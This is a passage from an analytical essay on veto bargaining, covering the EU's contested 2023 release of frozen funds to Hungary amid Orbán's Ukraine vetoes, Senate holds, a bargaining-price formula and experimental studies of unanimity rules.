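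The Conditionality Regulation required the Commission to reassess Hungary within a year of the Council's decision, by 15 December 2023, so the Commission had to make a decision about Hungary that week. But that deadline applied to the €6.3 billion that it kept frozen, and gave it no reason to release the €10.2 billion on the same day.

The decision gave Hungary the right to claim back €10.2 billion of spending on approved projects over several years, rather than an immediate payment. The Commission had 60 days to pay each claim and said it could block payments again if Hungary weakened the reforms. Another €11.7 billion of the regional money stayed frozen. Including the recovery fund, about €21 billion remained unavailable.

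Hungary did have one other payment on the way. On 8 December the Council had approved a revised recovery plan with an added chapter on energy, which entitled Hungary to an advance of €920 million, mostly in loans. Hungary did not have to meet the super milestones first, because any member state could ask for such an advance. The EU could recover the money if Hungary never qualified for the rest.

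On the afternoon of 13 December, before the Commission announced the release, the leaders of the European Parliament's four main groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to object. They asked her to wait at least until the elections to the National Judicial Council finished on 10 January, Euronews (2023) reported. The reform relied on that council to restrain the head of the courts office, and they wanted to see the council working before the Commission paid. Waiting would have delayed Hungary's money by four weeks, but it would also have put the decision after the summit.

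### What Orbán allowed and what he blocked

Orbán's government had already connected the two subjects. On 12 December his political director, Balázs Orbán, who is not related to him, told Bloomberg that Hungary might accept the aid for Ukraine if the EU released all its frozen money. He said the EU had created the link by trying to fund the aid through a revised EU budget. A government cut off from much of the EU budget does have some reason to object when other members want to enlarge it. But Hungary's frozen money had nothing to do with whether Ukraine needed the aid or would spend it well.

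For weeks before the European Council met on 14 December, Orbán had said he would refuse to open membership talks with Ukraine. In the early evening he left the room, reportedly at the suggestion of the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz. The other 26 leaders approved the talks, and Orbán immediately called the decision bad and said Hungary wanted no part in it.

He had given up less than it seemed, because opening talks does not make a country a member and every later stage also needs unanimity. He told Hungarian radio the next morning that his government would have about 75 more opportunities to stop the process, and Hungary did later prevent the talks from moving forward.

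The leaders then turned to the EU's long-term budget, which included €50 billion for Ukraine from 2024 to 2027 (€33 billion in loans and €17 billion in grants). Orbán vetoed it in the early hours of 15 December. In the same radio interview he said that Hungary should receive all of its frozen money, not half or a quarter. The leaders adjourned until the new year.

If the Commission had hoped to buy both decisions, it got only one. Orbán received access to about a third of the frozen money and let through a decision he could obstruct later. He was using the other to ask for the remaining two-thirds.

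### Seven weeks of pressure

During the break, the other governments prepared for another refusal by working on ways to fund Ukraine without Hungary. Some officials also spoke of reviving Article 7 of the EU treaty, which lets the other members suspend a government's voting rights. On 18 January 2024 the European Parliament passed a resolution condemning the release of the €10.2 billion as premature and politically motivated.

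The best-known threat came from a document by EU officials that the Financial Times described on 28 January, four days before the next summit. If Orbán refused again, the newspaper reported, the other leaders might declare publicly that they could not imagine giving Hungary more EU money. Investors might then lose interest in the country, its currency could fall and the government would pay more to borrow. The document listed Hungary's weak points, including a large budget deficit, high inflation and dependence on foreign companies drawn by cheap labour and EU subsidies.

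The Council's secretariat, the civil service that supports ministers and leaders, confirmed that it had written the document. It described the document as a background note on Hungary's economy and denied that it was a plan or reflected the negotiations. Hungarian officials called it blackmail. As the newspaper reported it, the document did more than describe an economy, because it set out a sequence of steps and their likely consequences. But nobody has shown that the leaders adopted it, and officials in Brussels write many papers about options that nobody pursues.

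The published threat also can't have been the only reason for Orbán's retreat, because Hungary had already begun to move. Its EU minister, János Bóka, told the same newspaper that his government had sent Brussels a compromise on 27 January, the day before the report appeared. Hungary was now willing to fund the aid from the EU budget and even through joint borrowing, provided that it could change its mind later. Officials may have made similar threats in private before 27 January.

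The European Commission made no public offer of more money during these weeks. In a letter signed on 26 January, the budget commissioner, Johannes Hahn, restated its position that Hungary had to meet every super milestone before it could receive recovery payments on request. Discussions on academic freedom, asylum and the child-protection law had got no further than a first exchange about academic freedom. Hahn attached a table, requested at a meeting two days earlier, of the sums Hungary could now claim up to 2030.

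### The deal of 1 February 2024

On the morning of 1 February Orbán met Scholz, the French president Emmanuel Macron, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni, von der Leyen and the European Council's president, Charles Michel. The full meeting had barely started when Michel announced that all 27 leaders had agreed to the €50 billion.

Hungary had wanted to divide the aid into yearly portions of €12.5 billion, each requiring unanimous approval, which would have given Orbán a new veto every year until 2027. The leaders refused. Their conclusions provide for a yearly debate on how the aid is working, based on a Commission report. In two years, "if needed", the leaders would also ask the Commission to propose a review as part of the next long-term budget. Neither provision lets one government stop the payments.

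Orbán also obtained a sentence recalling what the leaders had agreed in December 2020 about the Conditionality Regulation, including that the Commission should apply it fairly and objectively. He said afterwards that he had won a control mechanism and a guarantee that Hungary's frozen money would not go to Ukraine. The published text contains no new money for Hungary, and the Council's measures under the Conditionality Regulation stayed in force.

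So Orbán refused the aid to Ukraine in December while demanding the rest of Hungary's money, then accepted it in February in return for a debate and a possible review. His veto still left Ukraine uncertain about the aid for nearly seven weeks, at a time when American aid had stalled in Congress. The final deal gave him very little compared with what he had asked for.

### Three accounts of the same release

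The Commission says Hungary had asked for an assessment in July, had carried out the reforms and was entitled to the result. According to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*, the Commission argued at a court hearing in October 2025 that it was obliged to release the money once Hungary had met the milestones. Scholz publicly denied that the release was connected to Hungary's eventual consent.

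Parliament's lawyers replied that the Commission had looked too narrowly at the milestones and ignored wider problems with the rule of law. Many members also believe there was a bargain. Daniel Freund, a German Green who helped start the lawsuit, asked in *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins* (2025) whether von der Leyen's Commission had used EU funds to buy Orbán's approval. Outside Parliament, Amnesty International and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, argued that the reform did not adequately address the concerns raised by Brussels (International IDEA, 2023).

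The Hungarian government said the EU had already acted politically when it withheld money that belonged to Hungary. Two days before the release, the minister for regional development, Tibor Navracsics, said that the Commission was under pressure from members of the European Parliament and feared for its own survival, according to Telex's *European Commission releases €10 billion for Hungary* (2023). He had a point about the pressure, since Parliament can dismiss the Commission by a vote of no confidence and von der Leyen would need its votes for a second term in 2024. The Commission therefore faced demands to satisfy Orbán before the summit and Parliament before the European elections.

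### Parliament's case in court

The European Parliament sued the Commission on 25 March 2024 (case C-225/24), asking the Court of Justice to annul the release. It argued that the Commission had misjudged Hungary's reforms, failed to give proper reasons and misused its powers. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta published her Opinion on 12 February 2026. Advocates General are members of the Court who propose a solution before the judges deliberate. Their Opinions don't bind the judges, but rulings typically follow them (Euronews, 2026).

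Ćapeta advised the Court to annul the decision because the Commission had applied its own conditions wrongly and had not given its reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) summarised her reasoning in a press release, and *CJEU Case C-225/24 / Opinion*, a page by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reproduces some key passages.

She argued that the Commission has a good deal of discretion when it decides what a country must do to receive the money, but in principle none when it checks whether the country has met those requirements. She allowed one exception, for cases where a requirement is not fully met but the EU's money is no longer at risk. The Commission may then still pay, provided it explains why.

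In December 2022 the Commission told Hungary that it would consider the condition fulfilled once the reforms were in place and "those amendments are being applied". Ćapeta found that the Commission had allowed payments before the required reforms were in force or being applied. The Commission replied that the reform act was in force by then and that a nine-month transition for the National Judicial Council concerned only management and organisation. It called the requirements for electing the council's members marginal, although the group leaders had asked von der Leyen to wait for those elections.

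Ćapeta also thought the Commission had not properly assessed the reforms of the Kúria, appointments to the Constitutional Court or the right of judges to refer questions to the EU court. She faulted it for ignoring newer Hungarian laws that might undo the reforms. On 12 December 2023, the day before the release, Hungary's parliament had passed a "protection of national sovereignty" law that created an office to investigate groups suspected of serving foreign interests. The Commission knew about the law and said it had no evidence that the law would weaken the protections. Ćapeta replied that nothing in the decision showed that the Commission had considered the law.

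Ćapeta rejected one of the European Parliament's arguments, that the president of the Kúria might stay in office indefinitely if Hungary's parliament could not agree on a successor. She called this too hypothetical, and pointed out that the Commission had never asked Hungary to change how its parliament elects the president.

She also argued that the Commission had not met its duty under the EU treaties to explain its decisions. It had neither published this one nor explained why it was departing from the requirements it had set in 2022. She wrote that it owed an explanation to all EU citizens as well as to Hungary, because it was releasing public money that had been frozen over rule-of-law concerns.

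She rejected the claim that the Commission had misused its powers. Under EU law, an institution misuses its powers when it takes a decision mainly for a purpose other than the one for which it has the power. A court needs objective and consistent evidence of that purpose, and suspicious timing is rarely enough. According to the extracts, Parliament alleged that the Commission had given Hungary a favourable assessment in exchange for Orbán leaving the room. It pointed to several things:

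- Orbán had repeatedly linked funding for Ukraine to Hungary's frozen funds.
- Posts on social media showed him outside the room during the decision.
- A member of the Commission had made statements that Parliament thought revealing.
- The Commission had drafted the decision only in English.
- Hungary received a payment on 27 December, when the Commission was closed.
- The Commission had no obligation to finish its assessment by 13 December and did not explain why it hadn't waited for the reforms to apply.

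These details show that the Commission was in a hurry and that Orbán wanted a trade, but not that the Commission agreed to one. Parliament had not been able to examine the correspondence between the Commission and Hungary from 11 to 13 December, where evidence of an agreement would most likely be. Ćapeta concluded that the claim was not sufficiently substantiated, which leaves open whether there was a bargain. She didn't need to settle the question because the other two arguments were enough for annulment.

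### No judgment yet

The Court had not ruled by autumn 2026. In August, eucrim's register of EU court cases listed *Case C-225/24* at the Opinion stage, and a later European Law Blog article on the Hungarian universities cited the Opinion but no judgment. In May, Joanna Demopoulou had expected a ruling late in the year (*Three Readings of One Decision*, Verfassungsblog, 2026).

Telex's *Commission's 2023 decision to unfreeze billions for Hungary should be 'annulled'* (2026) reported that an annulment might not lead to repayment or an immediate new freeze. The Commission would have to decide what follows from the ruling. René Repasi, a German member of the European Parliament and professor of European law, told Politico that if Hungary owed money and did not return it, the Commission could deduct it from other payments.

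Orbán lost the election of April 2026. Even if the money did buy his consent, any repayment would fall to the government of his successor, Péter Magyar, who campaigned on getting the remaining funds released faster.

### How likely is a purchase?

If the Commission bought Orbán's cooperation, the deal might have been explicit, with somebody at the Commission promising the money and Orbán promising to leave the room. It might also have been tacit, with no promises. The Commission knew what Orbán wanted and when the leaders would meet, and Orbán could see what the Commission had done and decide how helpful to be. A court would find no evidence of a tacit exchange in the correspondence.

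The timing seems unlikely to be pure coincidence, though that is possible. Hungary had applied in July, and a three-month assessment with several rounds of questions could easily have ended in December. But the Commission could have chosen another date. No deadline for the €10.2 billion fell that week, the leaders of Parliament's main groups had asked the Commission to wait, and the council at the centre of the reform had not finished its elections. The summit is the most obvious reason for deciding on the 13th.

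If Ćapeta is right that Hungary had not yet met the conditions, the Commission's explanation also becomes weaker, because it could no longer argue that it had to pay. But a legal error wouldn't prove that the Commission paid Hungary to lift its veto. The Commission may have wanted to show Hungary that reform would be rewarded, or it may have trusted that the remaining steps would follow. Demopoulou considers the case borderline and argues that any decision by the Commission would have looked political. The conditions require a judgment about whether reforms are good enough, and the Commission always makes that judgment under political pressure.

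Her argument has some force. If the Commission had waited for the elections of 10 January, it would have decided in the middle of Orbán's veto on the aid, and critics would have suspected it of paying Hungary to lift that veto instead. But this does not excuse the Commission's failure to give its reasons. A published decision that went through each requirement would have let outsiders check whether Hungary deserved the money, even if they still distrusted the timing.

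The evidence that the release secured Hungary's agreement to the aid is much weaker. Orbán blocked the aid soon after the December release and asked for more money. The February deal gave him no extra money, and he accepted it while the other governments were threatening to isolate him and preparing to go ahead without him. The December money may still have made him more willing to compromise.

By comparison, the €6.3 billion that the Commission refused to unblock in December 2023 stayed frozen through the summit, the veto and the February deal. The Council ended the freeze in October 2026 after Magyar's government adopted anti-corruption reforms, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026), and restored Hungary's access to the EU's student exchange and research programmes. By then only €4.2 billion was left to release. Hungary had probably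 lost the other €2.1 billion for good, because the EU cancels suspended commitments if the suspension lasts more than two years.

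## Why does a right to refuse carry a price, and what sets it?

In December 2022 Hungary dropped two vetoes, and the other governments suspended €1.2 billion less of its EU money than the Commission had proposed. A year later Tuberville gave up most of his hold on more than 400 officers and got no concession. Both could refuse something others badly wanted, so the right to refuse can't by itself explain what a blocker gets. That also depends on how easily the others can manage without the blocker's consent, and on what they expect to happen next time if they make a concession.

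### Veto players and the cost of unanimity

The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Change is possible only if there is an alternative that every veto player prefers to that policy. Such alternatives become rarer as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart, but an extra veto player whose views lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference.

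By this definition, Hungary's government was a veto player whenever the EU treaties required unanimity, but a senator with a hold on a nominee is not one.

Tsebelis's theory mainly explains when a policy gets stuck. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock came closer to the question of price in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone choosing a voting rule for a group before knowing which side of future disputes he would be on. If a few members can decide for everyone, they may make decisions that hurt him. Requiring everyone's consent protects him from such decisions, but agreement takes more time and effort because the members have to divide the gains from any worthwhile project, and each can withhold consent to get a larger share. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, describe this as a kind of hold-up problem.

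On this argument, the best voting rule depends on how much harm a decision could do. Miller and Vanberg read Buchanan and Tullock as favouring majority voting for some matters, larger majorities for tax increases and perhaps unanimity for changes to the constitution.

Guttman objected in 1998 that unanimity could stop a project that greatly helps most people and slightly harms a few. Miller and Vanberg reply that if the gains exceed the losses, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead, so some version of the project could win everyone's consent. A payment for consent therefore isn't always extortion, because it may make up for a real loss. But the same right lets a member who would lose nothing ask for a payment, and the others often can't tell whether a claimed loss is real.

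### A simple formula for the price

Five quantities go a long way towards setting the price. "The others" here means everyone who wants the approval.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | What the approval is worth to the others |
| B | What the cheapest bypass would cost them, including time and political trouble |
| F | What paying would cost them later by inviting future blocks |
| r | The least the blocker will accept |
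| α | The blocker's share of the gain from a deal, between 0 and 1 |

Without a deal, the others can go round the blocker at a cost of B or give up something worth V. They will choose whichever costs less. If they make a deal, they pay the price and also bear F. The most they will pay is therefore

C = min(V, B) − F

where min(V, B) means the smaller of the two. If C is below r, there is no deal. Otherwise

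price = r + α(C − r)

This formula is a simplification made for this text and does not appear in this form in any of the work discussed here. Its core comes from John Nash, whose paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should satisfy. He proved that only one settlement satisfies them all, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. At a price p, the blocker gains p − r and the others gain C − p. Their product is largest when the two gains are equal, which puts the price halfway between r and C and makes α one half. Later economists allowed for unequal bargaining power by raising the blocker's gain to the power α and the others' gain to the power 1 − α before multiplying. The product is then largest at the price in the formula.

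Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how impatience can produce unequal shares. In his model, two players take turns proposing a division, and each refusal delays the deal. If a deal keeps 90% of its value for the blocker after each refusal but only 50% for the others, the blocker gets about 91% of the gain when he makes the first offer and 82% when the others do. If it keeps 90% for both sides, whoever makes the first offer gets only 53%. The loss from delay therefore affects α as well as V, and a blocker does best when waiting hurts the others more than it hurts him.

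In Rubinstein's model the players agree at once, because each can work out what the other will accept. Tuberville's dispute lasted ten months. One reason disputes last is that neither side knows the other's limits. Thomas Schelling gave another in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer can gain by making it hard for himself to back down, for instance by publicly promising supporters that he won't. The promise raises r, so the other side must meet the higher figure or go without a deal. But the blocker gets nothing if r rises above C, and the other side can make promises of its own.

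Politicians often bargain in front of voters, which adds to the problem. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that governments often use vetoes close to national elections to show that they are standing up to Brussels. A refusal that wins votes at home benefits the blocker even if nobody offers him anything to lift it, so r goes up. In Hwang's model, this can hurt the voters too. They can't see how hard bargaining is on their representative, and may replace one who gives in early because they suspect he finds it hard. To keep the job, a representative may hold out longer than he thinks is good for the voters.

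### The formula with numbers

Suppose the approval is worth 100 to the others, the cheapest bypass costs 40, and the blocker will accept no less than 10. If paying the blocker has no later cost, C is 40, which leaves a gain of 30 to divide. If the two sides split it equally, the price is 10 + 0.5 × 30, or 25.

If the others expect that paying will lead to future blocks that cost them 20, C drops to 20 and the price to 15. If they instead change their rules so that the bypass costs only 8, they won't pay the 10 that the blocker needs, so they use the bypass and he gets nothing.

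| Case | C | Price | Price if the bypass only caps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass, F = 0 | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| B = 40, F = 0 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| B = 40, F = 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| B = 8, F = 0 | 8 | No deal | No deal |

The last column assumes that the others can use the bypass only by walking out of the talks for good. They have no reason to walk out while the blocker's price is below the cost of the bypass, so threatening to do so achieves nothing. The two sides therefore divide V as though there were no bypass, and B only caps the price. In the main version, the bypass is what happens if the talks fail, so a cheaper bypass always lowers the price. Without a bypass, the price would be 55. A bypass costing 40 lowers it to 40, compared with 25 in the main version. A bypass costing 70 leaves it at 55, because using the bypass would be worse for the others than the deal the two sides would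 reach anyway.

Which version fits depends on whether the others can start preparing the bypass while they are still negotiating. In both 2023 disputes they did. In either version, a blocker gains little once the others have an easy way around him.

### Who suffers, and who can wait

The formula treats "the others" as a single party that both wants the approval and can grant the blocker's demand. Often they are different people. If the delay mostly hurts people who can't grant the demand, the person who can grant it feels pressure only to the extent that he cares about them or they can make trouble for him.

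The package deal of December 2022 came close to the simple case, because the governments that wanted Hungary's vote were also deciding how much of its money to suspend.

The blocker must also be able to wait. α already accounts for differences in patience, but it assumes both sides can hold out indefinitely. A blocker may face a deadline, or have allies who will abandon him. In December 2022 Hungary was about to lose most of its recovery grants for good, so it could hold up the other members for only a few weeks before the delay became very expensive for it. That probably helps explain why it dropped two vetoes for a fairly small reduction.

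### Applying the formula to 2023

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for the 2023 disputes. The table marks the guesses.

| | Tuberville's hold | Opening talks with Ukraine | €50 billion for Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | High (guess) | High (guess) | Very high (guess) |
| B | 689 hours for 273 officers in August, much less once a rule change was likely to pass | No bypass known, so no limit | Paying Ukraine outside the EU budget; extra cost is a guess |
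| F | High (guess) | Moderate (guess) | High, after the earlier release (guess) |
| r | More than a vote on repeal, which he refused | Low, since he could block later steps (guess) | Very low by February, judging by what he accepted |
| α | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Price paid | None | Disputed: nothing, or access to €10.2 billion | A yearly debate and a possible review |

With so many guesses, the formula could fit almost any outcome after the fact. It is more useful for identifying which explanations are consistent with what happened.

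The rule change is the obvious explanation for Tuberville's defeat, since it cut B, much as in the example where B falls to 8. But it can't explain why there was no deal in the previous nine months, when B was at its highest. Either the administration would never have accepted his minimum terms, or the delay was hurting people who couldn't meet them. Both are plausible. Giving in would have shown all 100 senators that they could change Pentagon policy by holding up promotions, so F was probably large. And while Austin could have withdrawn the policy, the delay hurt officers and their families, who had nothing to offer Tuberville.

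Unlike a sum of money, Tuberville's demand was also hard to divide, because the travel policy would either stay or go. The only smaller concession on offer was the floor vote on repeal, which he turned down. Outsiders can't tell whether his public promise to hold out had made it too hard to back down, as Schelling would suggest, or whether he simply preferred defeat to a symbolic vote.

Just before the summit, experts told the Kyiv Independent for its article *EU unblocks 10 billion euros for Hungary* that the EU wouldn't be able to get round a Hungarian veto on opening membership talks with Ukraine. Daniel Hegedűs of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, could not see why Orbán would give up such a valuable bargaining chip. Within about a day, Orbán had left the room and let the talks open. He gave up little by doing so, since he could still block nearly every later step, and a low r is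 compatible with either a small price or a large one. The lack of a way round the veto therefore raises the most that the others might have paid, but it doesn't show that they paid it.

Pressure is a rival explanation. The Finnish research institute FIIA counts the episode among several in which important governments pushed back hard and persuaded Hungary to withdraw a veto. In the formula, such pressure lowers r by making refusal worse for the blocker. It could even push r below zero, so that he is better off consenting without any payment. Pressure and payment can also work together, and the timing of the release isn't enough to tell how much of each there was.

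The aid was different because the others could pay Ukraine themselves. Sources told Reuters before the summit, according to the Kyiv Independent, that the EU might offer a smaller sum for a shorter period, or that the other 26 countries might contribute nationally. B here is the extra trouble and uncertainty of raising the money separately, not the €50 billion, which they meant to spend anyway. Over the following weeks, their preparations lowered B and their threats lowered r. Orbán had asked for all of Hungary's frozen funds and settled for a debate, so his public demand was far above his real minimum.

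Hegedűs told the Kyiv Independent that Orbán wanted to sabotage Ukraine as well as get money, because a successful democracy next door would reflect badly on his own rule. If sabotage had been his overriding aim, r would have been enormous and he would not have accepted the February deal. The motive may still have made him a harder bargainer.

Another danger of making a concession to a blocker is that he may keep blocking after he gets it. Hungary vetoed €500 million to repay EU members for weapons they had sent to Ukraine, complaining that Ukraine had put OTP, Hungary's largest bank, on a list of "war sponsors". Ukraine took the bank off the list, but Hungary kept blocking the money and said it had no guarantee that the listing wouldn't happen again. Anyone who makes a concession before the vote has to trust the blocker, which is a good reason to settle everything at one meeting, as the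 ambassadors did in December 2022.

### Unanimity in the laboratory

Experiments allow a more controlled test because the researcher sets V, r and the cost of delay. Miller and Vanberg gave groups of three Oxford students £20 to divide. Half of the 48 students could pass a proposal with two votes, and the other half needed all three. Everyone in a group proposed a division and voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked one proposal at random as the vote that counted. If it failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Each student did this 15 times with changing partners and was paid according to one of the 15 results.

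Self-interested players would accept about 30%, because someone who refuses can expect an average of one third of the 90% that remains in the next round. Under majority rule, the proposer needs to give 30% to only one person and can keep 70%, while the third gets nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer has to give 30% to each of the others and keeps 40%. In either case, the first proposal should pass.

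In the experiment, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of this gap arises because three people are less likely to agree than two. But individual students also rejected more offers at the break-even level, 64% under unanimity compared with 48% under majority rule. They accepted about nine in ten offers above 31% under either rule.

The paper suggests that a student who refuses under majority rule risks being left out of the next proposal, while under unanimity nobody can be left out. It has only 22 cases in which a group moved on after a veto under unanimity. On average, the students who vetoed had turned down 28% and were offered 32% in the next round. But if the 32% was a share of the £18 then remaining, as the design implies, their offer rose by only 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76, while their group lost £2.

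The delay was small. Under unanimity, a 30% chance of losing a tenth of the money costs about 3% of it on average, compared with a little over 1% under majority rule. The gap in pass rates is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the authors warn that their test treats votes by the same people as independent. In a follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found more failed proposals in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups, but the difference didn't grow with group size as they had expected.

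Under unanimity, nearly every proposal for dividing the money gave each person at least 30%, while under majority rule, 78% of the proposals in the last ten periods gave one person nothing. So when everyone has a veto and is equally willing to use it, nobody gets a premium, and the veto mainly protects people from being left out. This is the strongest argument for unanimity, and it resembles what supporters of the EU's rule say about small countries.

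Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, also used groups of three but let only one member block a majority's decision. According to Miller and Vanberg's summary, veto players got larger shares whether they were proposing or responding, and groups with a veto player took longer to agree. Hankyoung Sung gives more detail in his *Dissertation abstract* (2007). Some groups lost half their money after each failed proposal and others only 5%. Veto players' proposals won less support than other members' proposals. In groups with a veto player, the other members were the most willing to compromise and the veto player the least. Members of groups with no veto player fell in between.

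Sung found that veto players had excessive power when they could also make proposals, and he suggested limiting their right to propose, for instance by keeping them from chairing committees. A senator or government with a veto can't force through its own terms, but it can ask for something in return for dropping its objection, as Tuberville and Orbán both did.

In theory the result could be even more lopsided. Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, proved that members without a veto get nothing in equilibrium, because they compete with each other for a place in the majority while the veto player is always in it. He then studied deadlines and larger committees as ways to reduce the veto player's power. Sung's players without a veto consistently asked for more than the theory predicts they will get and tended to favour each other when proposing and voting, but this did not give them larger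 shares. A separate paper on trade talks, *Experimental Economic Approaches on Trade Negotiations* (Sung, 2007), again found that weaker players' attempts to join forces were ineffective, and recommended enforceable deadlines to limit delay.

Most of these experiments end when a group agrees, but governments and senators bargain repeatedly. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* models a committee that repeatedly divides money, with each agreement staying in force until the next one. There is always an equilibrium in which the veto player gradually takes almost everything. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* finds that, in a similar model, the other players protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares, because each knows he could be next. This is the reasoning behind F. Governments that expect to face many more vetoes have a reason to refuse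 even a small demand, provided they stick together.

*Why do People Veto?* (2000) reports an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. The researchers first asked responders how much money each of three strengths of veto was worth to them. Responders cared whether they had a veto but not how strong it was, while proposers feared a stronger veto more. This might help explain why senators value holds so highly even though a majority can overcome a hold on a nominee. The other side should still fear a veto according to its real strength, which is why B belongs in the formula.

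All this work is about dividing money. People also need each other's consent because each of them may know something the others don't. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested how well voting rules combine such private information. Majority rule with a right of veto did better than unanimity, because members with doubts could vote against a proposal without blocking it, which unanimity doesn't allow, and keep the veto for when they were sure. The price formula leaves out this benefit of a refusal.

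### What studies of Senate holds can show

Senate records are a poor source for what senators demanded in return for lifting a hold. In written testimony to a Senate committee, Steven Smith, a political scientist at Washington University in St Louis, said that holds had become an "all-purpose hostage-taking device" and that many were aimed at matters unrelated to the bill or nominee (Smith, 2003). Senators often stated their conditions when they placed a hold, but they did so in letters or private conversations with their leaders, and until 2007 no formal rule required them to publish anything.

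Since then the Senate has required public notice of holds, a rule it revised in 2011. Rackey and Clark (2023), in *Why reforming Senate holds can benefit the democratic process*, collected the notices from 2007 to June 2023 and found 109 holds. Of these, 66 were on nominations, only four of them military, and three were blanket holds. Tuberville's tactic was therefore rare in the published record.

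The published record is very incomplete, though. Two senators, Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden, placed 70 of the 109 holds; they had campaigned for disclosure and followed the rule more diligently than their colleagues. Senators face no penalty for ignoring it, and Musgrave (2022), in *No secret holds barred*, found that they were still breaking it more than a decade after the Senate had supposedly abolished secret holds. Smith had predicted this in 2003, suspecting that party leaders found secrecy convenient because a minority leader could blame an objection on an unnamed colleague.

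Historians have better data on Senate holds from the years before disclosure, because some leaders kept the letters requesting them. *The Politics of Obstruction* (Howard and Roberts, 2015) combines records from the papers of two Republican leaders, Howard Baker and Bob Dole, covering eight Congresses between 1977 and 1996. Evans and Lipinski had earlier found in the Baker papers that a hold significantly reduced a bill's chance of passing, especially if a member of the majority party had placed it.

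The result was different for nominees. *Obstruction and the Politics of Civilian Nominations* (Howard and Roberts 2020) used Dole's records on civilian nominees from 1987 to 1996. It found that a hold significantly delayed a nominee and made a recorded vote more likely, but found no evidence that held nominees failed more often than others. The Senate had not yet lowered the threshold for cloture, so the result isn't just a consequence of today's easier rules. It is consistent with many senators wanting something and letting the nominee through once they got it or gave up, but also with their wanting only a delay. The study measured what happened to the nominees, so it can't show how many senators got a concession.

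A senator's choice of target can also be informative. The LSE's *Why US Senators obstruct some executive agency nominations over others* describes Ian Ostrander's study of more than 8,000 nominations to executive agencies over 25 years. The average nominee waited 120 days, and some more than 400 or 500. Senators tended to delay nominations with more policy value and public importance. A senator looking for leverage would choose those because V is higher, but so would a senator with honest objections, because the wrong person in an important job does more harm.

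Holds can also provoke more holds, because when a few senators use every procedural weapon, the others feel defenceless unless they do the same. Smith feared an "arms race of hold and counter-hold". In September 1989 Dole complained that Republicans were holding up a Republican president's nominees, and said he had not worked out what those nominees had to do with another nomination.

### Counting vetoes in the EU

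EU vetoes are a little better documented, because journalists report many of them. Ovádek's *Tracking EU Member States’ Vetoes* counts every reported case since June 2011 of a government blocking a measure that needs unanimity, even temporarily. By March 2025 he had found 44 vetoes by 15 countries on 36 issues. Zsiros's *The EU wants to end the era of national vetoes* cites a later count of 46. Heinz and Batista Cabanas cite a still later total of 48, of which Hungary accounts for 44% and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria for two vetoes each.

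Every EU member has the same right to refuse, yet Hungary used it as often as the next several countries combined, so the right alone is clearly not enough to produce refusals. Hungary under Orbán differed in what it wanted and in how little it minded annoying its partners. From late 2022 it could also demand the release of billions of euros in frozen EU funds, which gave it more to gain from a veto than a government with nothing to demand.

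Ovádek warns against reading too much into veto totals. A veto on a tax law counts the same as one on the wording of a foreign policy statement, and governments block many more statements now that the EU has a High Representative who issues them. Old vetoes can disappear from the count because nobody bothers to put a hopeless subject on the agenda. Greece blocked membership talks with Macedonia for over a decade in a dispute about the country's name. A government that knows another will object can also benefit without speaking up, which makes the reported objector look more isolated than it is.

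The counts also leave out threats to veto, which Zsiros notes every member has made at some point. When bargaining over consent works, most concessions would follow threats, and if the others concede in time, there is no veto to count. The list of vetoes therefore shows where bargaining failed or dragged on, and gives little evidence of what successful threats gained.

The veto count offers a rough check on F, the cost of inviting more blocks by paying. Ovádek (2025) found that nine of Hungary's 18 vetoes up to March 2025 had come since October 2023. The rate rose to about six a year, from less than one a year over the previous twelve years. Hegedűs believed that compromise had taught Orbán to seek further concessions, and the increase did follow the package deal of December 2022.

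This is much weaker evidence than it seems, however. The increase began two months before the Commission released the €10.2 billion, so the release can't have started it. Because of the war in Ukraine, the EU also faced many more decisions that needed unanimity and that Orbán disliked for other reasons. Measuring F properly would require a comparison with a similar government that had made the same threats and received nothing.

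## How do the others get round a single blocker?

A blocker has less leverage when the others can act without him. Since 2023 the Senate and the EU have both found easier ways to do that. The Senate created a procedure that lets a majority confirm dozens of nominees in one vote, even if a senator objects. EU governments have kept the unanimity rule but found several ways around it, each of which works only for some decisions.

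### Confirming a group without unanimous consent

The Democrats' 2023 plan for a temporary exception would have needed Republican votes. In September 2025 the Republicans, now in the majority, went further without Democratic help. By then a whole party was refusing consent, rather than one senator. Democrats had blocked most of President Trump's nominees for much of the year, according to Fox News' *Senate Republicans confirm nearly 50 of Trump's picks for energy, land management*. The Congressional Research Service found that the Senate had confirmed no civilian nominee without a roll call in the first nine months of that Congress.

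The majority leader, John Thune, submitted a resolution to let the Senate consider 48 named nominees together. Chuck Schumer, now the minority leader, objected that this was legislative business. Had the Senate agreed, the resolution would in effect have gone to a committee and then needed 60 votes to reach the floor. The Senate rejected his objection by 53 to 46, so a majority could take up the resolution without debate, as it can with other business about nominations.

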